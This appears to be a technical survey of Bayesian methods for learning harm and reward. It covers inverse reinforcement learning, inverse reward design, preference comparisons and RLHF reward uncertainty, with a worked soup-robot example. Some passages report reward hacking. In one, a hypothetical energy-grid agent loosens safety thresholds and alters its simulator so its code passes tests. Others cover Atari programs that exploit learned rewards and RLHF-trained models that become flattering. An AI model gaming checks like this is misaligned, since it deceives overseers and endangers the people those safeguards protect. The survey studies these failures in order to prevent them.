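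The method can still work if the person makes systematic mistakes. For example, a doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which data she ignores, learning c takes about as many decisions as before. If he doesn't know, he needs further assumptions, and the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell consider this model of mistakes more realistic than noisily rational choice, under which a doctor would sometimes fail at random to treat an obvious heart attack.

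These results are proofs, not experiments with people. They assume that the person minimises expected cost, which real people may not do, and that the observer knows the probabilities the person faces. The second assumption could easily fail in a home. If the mother has just heard the infant in the kitchen but the robot hasn't, the robot will take her walking past the empty cot as a sign that she doesn't mind the risk.

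### Weighing health against time in a search task

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied a situation of this kind by having 24 University of Michigan students play a computer game in which they searched a series of sites for threats. Each mission had a 25-minute limit and 40 sites, 23 of which contained a threat. At each site, the participant saw a drone's estimate of the threat level and a recommendation on whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced health by 5 points.

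The recommendation system assumed that each participant gave health a weight w and time a weight 1 − w. It kept a probability distribution over w and updated the distribution after every choice. In a simulation that preceded the study, the loss of health from an unprotected threat equalled the loss of time from using the armoured robot. A person should then use the robot when the probability of a threat exceeds (1 − w)/w, which is 43% if w is 0.7. If w is 0.5 or less, using the robot is never the better choice, so people with different weights in that range are hard to tell apart by their choices.

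The observation model also had to allow for participants who followed a recommendation because they trusted it. With probability t, the level of trust, a person accepts the recommendation whatever her values are. Otherwise she makes a noisily rational choice of her own, which matches the recommendation with probability p:

probability of accepting = t + (1 − t) × p

probability of rejecting = (1 − t) × (1 − p)

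Suppose that t is 0.8, and that p is 0.9 under one value of w and 0.1 under another. The person then accepts with probability 0.98 under the first value and 0.82 under the second, so acceptance is weak evidence for the first value, and it becomes weaker the more she trusts the system. She rejects with probability 0.02 under the first value and 0.18 under the second, so a rejection favours the second value by nine to one.

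Each participant played one mission with each of three versions of the system, without being told which was which. One version used fixed weights. Another learned the participant's weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive version learned her weights and adopted them.

| Average result | Fixed weights | Learned but not adopted | Learned and adopted |
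|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The versions differed statistically significantly on every measure except performance. Bhat and colleagues think performance changed little because participants usually had enough information to decide well by themselves. Learning the weights without adopting them made almost no difference to trust, so the benefit came from recommendations that matched what people wanted.

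The greater agreement suggests that the posterior was roughly right, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated the importance of health and time on a slider before each mission, though the study doesn't report how close the learned weights came to those ratings. The task was also simple, with only two objectives and two actions. In the simulation, a mismatch in values reduced trust only when threats were common. Trust also stayed low when the person and the system were both extremely cautious, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and precautions often turned out to be unnecessary.

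### Computing the posterior

The soup robot can calculate its likelihoods from how bad each of two routes is. But most behaviour consists of many small steps, and whether a step is sensible depends on where it leads. If the mother turns left in the hall, she may be starting the long way or going to fetch a spoon. To calculate how probable the turn is under a candidate harm function, the robot has to work out the best she could do afterwards.

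*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a way to infer a probability distribution over reward functions from observed behaviour, which is useful because several reward functions may explain the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a person keeps returning to a state that leads at random to itself or to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain why.

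They assumed that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where the Q-value Q is the total reward a person can expect if she takes that action now and the best actions from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. To find the Q-values for one candidate reward function, the robot must solve a planning problem by finding the best action in every state, and it must repeat this for every other candidate. The 64 reward functions for the simulated village therefore require 64 solutions. If the weights can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many candidates.

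Ramachandran and Amir therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that visits candidates in a random walk and spends more time at the probable ones. Suppose the walk is at h = 10 in the soup table, where the product of prior and likelihood is 0.1000, and the program proposes a move to h = 1, where the product is 0.0807. It accepts the move with probability 0.0807/0.1000, or 81%, and otherwise stays where it is. It always accepts a move to a candidate with a higher product. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each candidate equals that candidate's posterior probability. The program does not have to calculate the sum of all the products, which would be very hard for a large space.

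Each proposal still requires Q-values. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, reduces the computation by changing the reward function only slightly at each step and keeping the best plan found so far. If that plan is still the best under the new rewards, calculating its value takes little computation. Otherwise, a few adjustments are usually enough to find the new best plan. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

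Tests of the method used random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated agents that behaved well but not perfectly. The method recovered the true rewards more accurately than an earlier method that returned a single reward function, and its estimates also led to better plans. For a problem with 16 states, samples from the posterior looked very similar to the true distribution of rewards that could have produced the behaviour.

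An algorithm can avoid sampling by searching only for the most probable reward function. Choi and Kim (2011) took this approach and showed that most earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms fit the same framework. But Ramachandran and Amir warned that the posterior often has several peaks, so its highest point may represent it badly. In the soup example, a robot that kept only the most probable candidate, h = 10, would lose its uncertainty, even though the probability that h is lower is 0.6.

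Basic Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times, as Bajgar, Gatsis and colleagues point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their algorithm, ValueWalk, avoids this by sampling Q-values and working out the rewards from them, which takes a single subtraction:

reward of an action = its Q-value − γ × (expected Q-value of the best next action)

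Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an action has a Q-value of 5, the best next action has a Q-value of 6 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, because each Q-value depends on everything that may happen later. But ValueWalk is still a sampling method, and it becomes slow when there are many unknown quantities.

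Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sampling with variational inference, which assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, here a many-dimensional bell curve, and adjusts the curve until it fits. In their algorithm, QVIRL, a neural network gives each Q-value a mean and a spread, and determines how the Q-values vary together. These correlations matter because behaviour reveals only differences between Q-values. If every Q-value were 10 higher, people would act the same way. QVIRL trains the network to make the observed behaviour probable while keeping the rewards implied by its Q-values close to the prior.

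Representing the belief with bell curves requires some approximations. For example, the reward formula uses the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and that maximum doesn't follow a bell curve even when each Q-value does. QVIRL uses a formula from 1961 that combines the Q-values two at a time and treats each result as if it followed a bell curve.

To check how much accuracy this loses, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 8 × 8 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, which is slow but samples from the true posterior, and with AVRIL, a variational method from 2021 that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. With each method, they calculated a range for every square that should contain the true reward 90% of the time. The ranges contained it in 89% of squares for ValueWalk, 90% for QVIRL and 52% for AVRIL, even though the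 researchers had tuned AVRIL's main setting on similar grids.

Each program then acted on its average estimate of the rewards. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100, ValueWalk scored 75, QVIRL 71 and AVRIL −22. A robot meant to avoid harm would be dangerous if it were as overconfident as AVRIL, because it might dismiss a serious possibility such as h = 10 on very little evidence.

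The demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed noisily rational choice exactly, and QVIRL used the same β that generated their behaviour. The results therefore show that QVIRL can calculate the posterior well when its model of the demonstrator is correct, but not how often its ranges would contain a real person's true values.

QVIRL also worked in larger environments. In a simulated moon landing and a motorway driving task, it needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to match expert performance, though the other methods caught up when given more. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, it scored an average of 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading method that provides no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740.

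In these larger environments there was no true posterior to compare with, so nobody knows whether QVIRL's uncertainty was as accurate as it was on the grids. The designer also has to set by hand how much weight the prior gets relative to the demonstrations, whereas Bayes' rule determines that weight on the small grids. A robot's remaining doubt about harm would depend partly on this setting.

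## Inverse reward design: treating the written objective as evidence

Designers usually tell a robot what to do by writing an objective. Nobody can write down the true cost function, so they write a stand-in called a proxy. The soup robot's designer might define cost as minutes taken without thinking of infants. A robot that simply minimizes this proxy carries hot soup past the cot every time, and a better planner would not make it more careful.

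### What a fixed proxy can lead to

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how badly literal optimisation can turn out. In its model, a true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the designer fixes a proxy for that function before the agent learns how its environment works. After learning this, the agent carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions are "consequentialist" because they score only the outcome, not the actions that produce it.

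Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ignorant agents. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and stays on the floor. The second knows the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward function, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They consider settings where the first agent does much better on average, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two agents' performance levels.

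They also assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, and that these rewards are unrelated to which outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent that maximises the proxy then stays above the threshold only if the proxy carries enough information about the true reward function:

bits of information ≥ (1/a) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here V is the threshold, and ε is the average value achieved with an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. The number a is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it aims for. The expression in square brackets reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. That outcome is probably out of reach, so the designer must also supply alternatives, and the factor 1/a reflects how many.

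If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a 300-kilobyte file. So how worrying the theorem is depends on numbers nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent, for which an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They guess that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

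The independence assumption is also strong, because an agent that learned how bad one scald is would learn nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, though the groups are still independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large, because similar outcomes may all be out of reach.

They illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but could not list every trick in advance.

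One remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the useless agent if the agent maximises it weakly enough. Another remedy is to keep updating the objective while the agent works. Reinterpreting a fixed proxy is not enough, because their proof of failure also covers an agent that maximises its average estimate of the true reward. An agent that treats the proxy as evidence must also use its uncertainty in some other way, for example by acting cautiously or asking questions.

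### From a proxy to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to calculate that uncertainty. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach its target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She writes its reward function expecting it to meet grass and dirt paths. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function doesn't sensibly address. Under inverse reward design (IRD), the robot treats her reward function as evidence of what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

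Their central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. If the proxy has weights w̃, the true reward function has weights w*, and the training environment is M̃, then:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

To use the formula, the robot works out how it would behave in M̃ if it optimised the proxy. It records the average features of that behaviour as φ̃, then scores them with the candidate weights w*. A larger β represents a more reliable designer. The formula is written for rewards, so the exponent needs a minus sign if costs are used instead.

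The proxy's weights affect the inference only through the behaviour they produce in the training environment, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there are equally probable under any candidate true objective. The robot considers what else the designer could have written and how that would have changed its behaviour, as it would when interpreting a spoken instruction.

To turn the formula into a probability, the robot has to divide by a total over all the proxies the designer could have written:

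P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z̃(w*)

Z̃(w*) = sum of exp(β w*·φ) over all possible proxies, each with its own φ

The robot can't leave out this normalising constant, because it differs from one candidate to another. Without it, a candidate that gave a high reward to everything would look probable whatever the designer wrote.

If the weights can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ for each one. It also has to recompute the integral for every candidate w*. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable because the posterior has its own normalising constant, which is also hard to calculate.

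Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. In one, the robot samples a limited number of proxies and adds up their terms, together with a term for the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + sum of exp(β w·φᵢ) over the sampled proxies

Here φ_w describes the best behaviour under w, and φᵢ describes the behaviour that sampled proxy i produces. The extra term improved the results, probably because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often close to the whole sum, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the best one (Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*). The thesis also restores an exponential that is missing from this term in the 2017 paper.

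The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over courses of action:

Z(w) = (sum of exp(w·φ) over all courses of action)^β

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, the robot works out what it would do under the proxy, then learns as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where β is larger the more the robot trusts the designer.

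### The soup robot's written objective

Suppose the soup robot's designer can give passing close a weight of 0, 1 or 10, and she writes 0. Suppose also that β is 1 and that she expects the robot to take the best route under whatever weight she writes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume she expects the robot to make occasional mistakes, which would change the numbers somewhat.

If she wrote the proxy for a home without an infant, the robot would have taken the short way with any of the three weights. Each weight then has probability one third under every candidate, so the posterior equals the prior.

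If an infant was present, the robot would have taken the short route with a weight of 0 or 1 and the long route with a weight of 10. When the true h is 0, the short route costs 1 and the long route costs 3, so the probability that she writes 0 is exp(−1) / (2 exp(−1) + exp(−3)), or 0.468. The same calculation for the other candidates gives these results:

| Harm h of passing close | Prior | Posterior if no infant was present | Probability of writing 0 if an infant was present | Posterior if an infant was present |
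|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.468 | 0.689 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.311 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The designer wrote the same number in both homes. In the home with an infant, it nearly rules out serious harm, because a designer with an h of 10 would hardly ever have accepted the short way. In the other home, it gives no evidence about h, because a designer's failure to mention a hazard is informative only if she was aware of it.

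The approximation with pretend demonstrations gives 0.707, 0.293 and 0.00004 for the home with an infant, close to the exact answer. If β were 5, the robot would pretend to have seen the short way five times, and the probability that h is 0 would rise to 0.84.

If the designer had written 1 in the home with an infant, the posterior would have been the same as for 0, because both weights lead to the short way. If she had written 10, the posterior would have been 0.206, 0.253 and 0.541. The robot would treat the 10 as a warning but still allow a 46% chance that the short way is better. If she had expected the robot to make occasional mistakes, as in the original model, this chance would be 52%. The normalising constant matters here because the reward for the long way is −3 whatever h is. Without the constant, all three candidates would get the same likelihood, and the robot would learn nothing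 from the designer's 10.

All of this depends on the robot knowing what the designer was considering. Engineers can save the training map, but they can't easily record which parts of it she thought about. If the map included a cot that she never noticed, the robot would still take her 0 as a judgement about infants and become almost certain that h is at most 1.

Keeping the uncertainty also isn't enough to protect the infant. When training includes no infant, the average of h stays at 1.3, so a robot that minimises average cost still takes the short way, as it did before it read the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward ignores the uncertainty in the posterior, so their robot plans for the worst case among reward functions sampled from it.

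### Lavaland

They tested this combination in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The true reward function favours reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

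In the easiest version, the robot has a feature that identifies lava. The training map contains no lava, so any weight on that feature would have produced the same route, and the robot can infer that it shouldn't trust the proxy's weight on it.

Another version models reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. The robot has two sensors, which always agree on the training map. On the test map, one sensor reads some cells as the target while the other reads them as grass. A literal robot may head for these cells if its proxy relies on the sensor that reads them as the target. A robot using IRD infers that relying on either sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so it goes to the target that both sensors identify.

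The harder versions have no feature for lava. For each cell, the robot receives 50 numbers whose average and spread depend on the terrain. The designer has in mind a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In one version, a program fits a linear reward function to the raw numbers, using 1,000 sampled observations of the familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns rewards to the labels.

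Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chart the share of runs that entered lava but don't give exact numbers. With ready-made features, the robots that used IRD entered lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and reward-hacking tests. The results with raw observations were similar. Lava produces unusual combinations of readings, and reward functions that fit the training behaviour equally well assign different rewards to those combinations, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava.

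Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance of it labeling at least one lava cell as the target. By the time the robot considered its uncertainty, the classifier had discarded much of the information that might have revealed the problem. This matters for real robots because many of them act on labels from a vision system.

Lavaland shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but the test favoured it. The robot knew which training map the proxy was for, and the proxies came from the experimenters' program rather than from people trying to express what they wanted. The researchers also chose their planning method after comparing several in the same domain.

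"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges further limits. Its reward functions are linear, and IRD can't be expected to do well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward function. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent the true rewards. The model also treats a designer's errors as independent, but a real designer may repeat the same mistake. One who has never lived with a baby might forget infants in every home she designs for. Finally, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would lava.

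### Why ask for a proxy at all

If the robot isn't going to optimise the proxy, the designer could give it demonstrations instead. Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that proxies still have an advantage, because some actions, which he calls dominated, are not the best under any candidate reward function. A robot that infers a reward function and then acts on it will never copy a dominated action.

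For example, a person unused to steering the soup robot might guide it past the infant by a winding route that takes 4 minutes. This route is worse than the short one for every value of h, so the robot would not follow it. A designer who writes a weight avoids this problem, because any route the robot computes from that weight is the best one for some h. The advantage is larger for a robot arm with seven joints, which nobody could steer by controlling each motor directly.

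A proxy is also easier to design under IRD than under literal optimisation, because it needs to produce good behaviour only in the environment the designer is working with, not in every environment the robot may enter.

### A separate proxy for each environment

Designers test a reward function in several environments, and changing a weight to improve the robot's behavior in one often worsens it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a different proxy for each environment. The robot treats every proxy as evidence about the same true reward function and multiplies the likelihoods.

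Suppose the soup robot's designer writes 0 in nine homes without infants and 10 in one home with an infant. A program that averaged the weights would get 1 and send the robot past the cot. Under IRD, the nine zeros leave the belief unchanged because they made no difference to the robot's route. The 10 raises the posterior average of h to about 5.7, so the robot takes the long way.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who designed rewards for grid worlds and 60 who designed them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, either separately for each environment or jointly for all of them. The researchers then measured regret in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the amount of true reward a robot loses by acting on the resulting reward function instead of the true one.

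Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

The comparison could have confounded the benefit of dividing the task with the benefit of treating a proxy as evidence, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, which is some evidence that IRD helps with proxies written by people, but separate design still did significantly better.

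In further grid-world experiments, the advantage of dividing the task was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the task was easy with or without dividing it. With all five, the designer had to balance every weight at once even when working on a single environment. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

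They also found that an environment is easy to design for when many different weights produce the desired route, but that the robot learns less from it. The soup home with an infant has this problem to some extent, because weights of 0 and 1 lead to the same route. In a home where the detour took only half a minute, those two weights would lead to different routes.

In the studies, researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants had to find weights that produced it but didn't have to decide what they wanted. For harm, that decision may be the hardest part of the designer's work. The robots also planned with the average of the posterior, so the results don't show whether the remaining uncertainty was accurate enough to keep anyone safe.

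### Choosing which proxies to compare

A finished proxy shows what the designer considers best in the training environment, but little about how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. Overnight flights have caused no trouble so far, so she forgets to penalise them, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

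IRD would leave the assistant uncertain about Alice's preferences on overnight flights. In active IRD, the program offers her a small set of reward functions and asks which is best. Here it offers two that ignore layovers. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would not buy either if the $7 flight were available. She chooses the reward function that selects the $8 flight, which shows that avoiding a night in the air matters more to her than saving $2.

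Small sets of proxies can reveal more in the long run. If a designer who never makes mistakes picks the best of ten proxies, there are only ten possible answers. By asking her to compare two at a time, the program can eventually learn her complete ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million. It selects questions by expected information gain, so they tend to be ones whose answers it can't predict but Alice could answer reliably. It can also hold most of the weights fixed and ask her to adjust one or two, which is easier than comparing reward functions that differ in many ways.

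Mindermann and colleagues simulated 20 questions in each experiment, using a flight-shopping task and a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects that the robot should approach or avoid. Most experiments started with a million candidate reward functions. Larger sets gave better results on the first question, but even randomly chosen small sets overtook full IRD after as few as five questions. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further.

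In one test, the true reward function included hundreds of interactions between features, but the questions offered only weighted sums. The program could still learn the true function if its candidate functions included such interactions. When it wrongly assumed that the true function was a weighted sum, it became confident and then performed badly in new environments.

The designers in these experiments were simulated, and they answered according to the same formula and β that the program used to interpret their answers. Real people might find the comparisons harder, and Mindermann and colleagues say that user studies are still needed. Their method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. In a home without an infant, every proxy sends the soup robot the short way, so no choice between proxies can reveal h. The designer would have to add an infant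 to the simulation. Mindermann and colleagues suggest actively designing environments as future work.

### When a language model writes the proxy

Recent work has concentrated on writing better proxies rather than inferring the intended objectives behind them. *RDA* (2026) defines the automated designer's task as finding a reward function that will train a robot to follow a given text or video instruction well. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes Eureka, a 2024 system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions as code and an evolutionary search tests hundreds of them in simulation.

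IRD's central assumption may suit such a system better than a person. The search keeps a proxy because it led to high-scoring behaviour in the training environment, and the simulator records that environment exactly. However, the search judges behaviour by a score that someone else has supplied, so the posterior would be over the function behind that score, which may itself omit infants. To learn about the true cost function, the robot would also need an observation model of how people choose the score.

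Some recent methods do consider uncertainty. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a system that looks for ambiguous parts of the generated reward code and refines them. This can reduce doubt about how to write the reward function, but unlike IRD it does not work out what the finished function leaves open. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) presents a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models, and cites the original IRD paper. As with Alice's robot, the makers of a robot with a machine-written proxy need to record the environments in which they tested the proxy, so that the robot can tell a hazard they accepted from one they never saw.

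## Learning harm from comparisons between outcomes

Another way to learn about harm is to ask people which of two outcomes is worse. They don't have to write a formula or be able to bring about either outcome themselves, and they can compare outcomes that are impossible in their own home. The usual observation model for their answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

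probability of saying that A is worse than B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of A − cost of B)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives each answer a probability of one half when the costs are equal. It is the noisily rational choice model with two options, so the robot can use Bayes' rule as before.

Suppose the soup robot asks the infant's father three questions. Each compares the short way, which takes 1 minute and passes close to the infant, with a longer route that avoids him. With β at 1, the father's answers change the probabilities as follows:

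| Answer | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Passing close is worse than a 3-minute route | 0.284 | 0.320 | 0.396 |
| Passing close is worse than a 6-minute route | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.981 |
| A 15-minute route is worse than passing close | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.981 |

The first answer has the same effect as the mother's single detour because it concerns the same two routes. The second concerns a route that the house doesn't have, and it nearly settles the value of h. If h were 1, passing close would cost 2 and the longer route 6, so the father would give this answer less than 2% of the time. The third answer changes almost nothing because it was likely under all three candidate values of h. It would matter if the robot also considered an h of 50.

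### Scale and zero point

The formula contains only β multiplied by a difference in cost, so doubling every cost and halving β would leave the probability of each answer unchanged. Comparisons therefore measure cost differences only relative to the noise that the designer assumes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one, partly by assuming that the noise has a scale of exactly 1.

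Because the soup robot measures both time and harm in minutes, it can still learn how many minutes the harm is worth. Whatever β is, a person is equally likely to give either answer when the longer route takes 1 + h minutes. But the robot's confidence depends on β. If the designer had set β to 0.1 instead of 1, the father's first two answers would have raised the probability that h is 10 to only 0.21, not 0.98.

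Comparisons also can't determine the zero point of the harm scale. If every outcome were 100 minutes worse, people would give the same answers. The father's answers may show that passing close is much worse than the detour, but they don't show whether either is acceptable. To learn that, the robot would have to add another option, such as leaving the soup in the kitchen, and even then it would know only how the routes compare with that option.

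Outcomes also have to be linked by chains of comparisons, a long-known condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) restates. If the parents compare soup routes only with other soup routes, and ways of tidying toys only with each other, the robot gets two separate scales. The same problem arises with language models, because people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. So the comparisons alone can't show that a response to a medical question is more harmful than one to a cooking question.

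Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that a robot doesn't need to identify a single reward function if all the ones that fit the data lead to the same decision. To choose between two known routes, for example, it only needs to know which is better.

### A single reward model

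Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models from comparisons, produces a single estimate of the reward function rather than a posterior. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, finding the scores that make people's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

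The result is a point estimate, a single best guess. If h could take any value, the father's three answers would be most probable with an h of about 9.5. But any h between 7 and 12 would make them at least about 90% as probable as that, and the point estimate doesn't show this range. After only the first two answers, maximum likelihood would give no best value, because raising h always makes both answers more probable.

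The missing uncertainty matters because training pushes a model toward high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models trained this way may become long-winded or flattering. A developer who has only the score can't tell whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or on none. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the result of reducing people's varied values to a reward model "a single, uncalibrated scalar".

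### Bayesian inference from 66 comparisons

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that keeping the whole posterior can take little computation. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function, but comparing two complete recordings needs no planning. The program adds up the rewards in each recording and puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula.

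Their method, Bayesian REX, first trained a neural network to summarise each screen of an Atari game in 64 numbers. It then froze the network and treated the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, so only the 64 weights remained uncertain. The program could add up the numbers for each recording once and reuse the totals for every candidate set of weights.

Twelve recordings of mediocre video game play form 66 pairs. Given a label for the better recording in each pair, a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior over reward functions in about 5 minutes. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor to draw one sample. In all five games tested, programs trained on the average reward function from the posterior beat the best recording. In Breakout they averaged 391 points, compared with 32 for the best recording.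 But the labels came from the true game scores, so these results don't show how well the method works when people label pairs incorrectly.

In small grid worlds, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX, which learns from comparisons, when it had more than five optimal demonstrations. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were imperfect but ranked.

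Brown and colleagues also used the posterior to look for reward hacking. In Beam Rider, a program that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out after nearly 100,000 steps. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained programs, although its real score was 0. Anyone comparing only averages would have preferred it, but at the 5th percentile of the posterior its predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that trained program.

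This check gave a misleading result in Breakout. The program with by far the highest real score, 401, had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that never released the ball had 1.0. The good program played unlike any of the recordings, so the posterior correctly reflected high uncertainty about it and included reward functions that gave it very low scores. Brown and colleagues corrected the result by adding one recording of each program to the ranking, which changed the 5th percentiles to 289 and −13.5 respectively.

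### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Developers have two main ways to recover some of this uncertainty for language models. One is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. The models should agree where the comparisons determine the score, so their disagreement measures uncertainty. To save computation, developers often share one large network among the models and train only a small final part separately for each.

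Ensembles are usually small, so their measure of doubt is itself uncertain. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the estimated variance has a typical error of 71% with five models. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models by the same formula. The models may also share a mistake. For example, if none of the comparisons involved infants, all five models could give no weight to harm to infants.

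The missing zero point can also make models look far more uncertain than they are. Suppose one model gives two routes harm scores of 2 and 3, and another gives them 102 and 103. The models agree on the difference between the routes, but their scores for each route are 100 apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, recommends adding a training term that keeps each model's scores centred on zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

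The other approach is a Bayesian reward model. The developer freezes the large network, as in Bayesian REX, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. The Laplace approximation represents this distribution as a bell curve centred on the most probable weights. With a single feature z, a simplified version gives:

uncertainty of the score = |z| / √(λ + sum of the squared differences in z between the compared outcomes)

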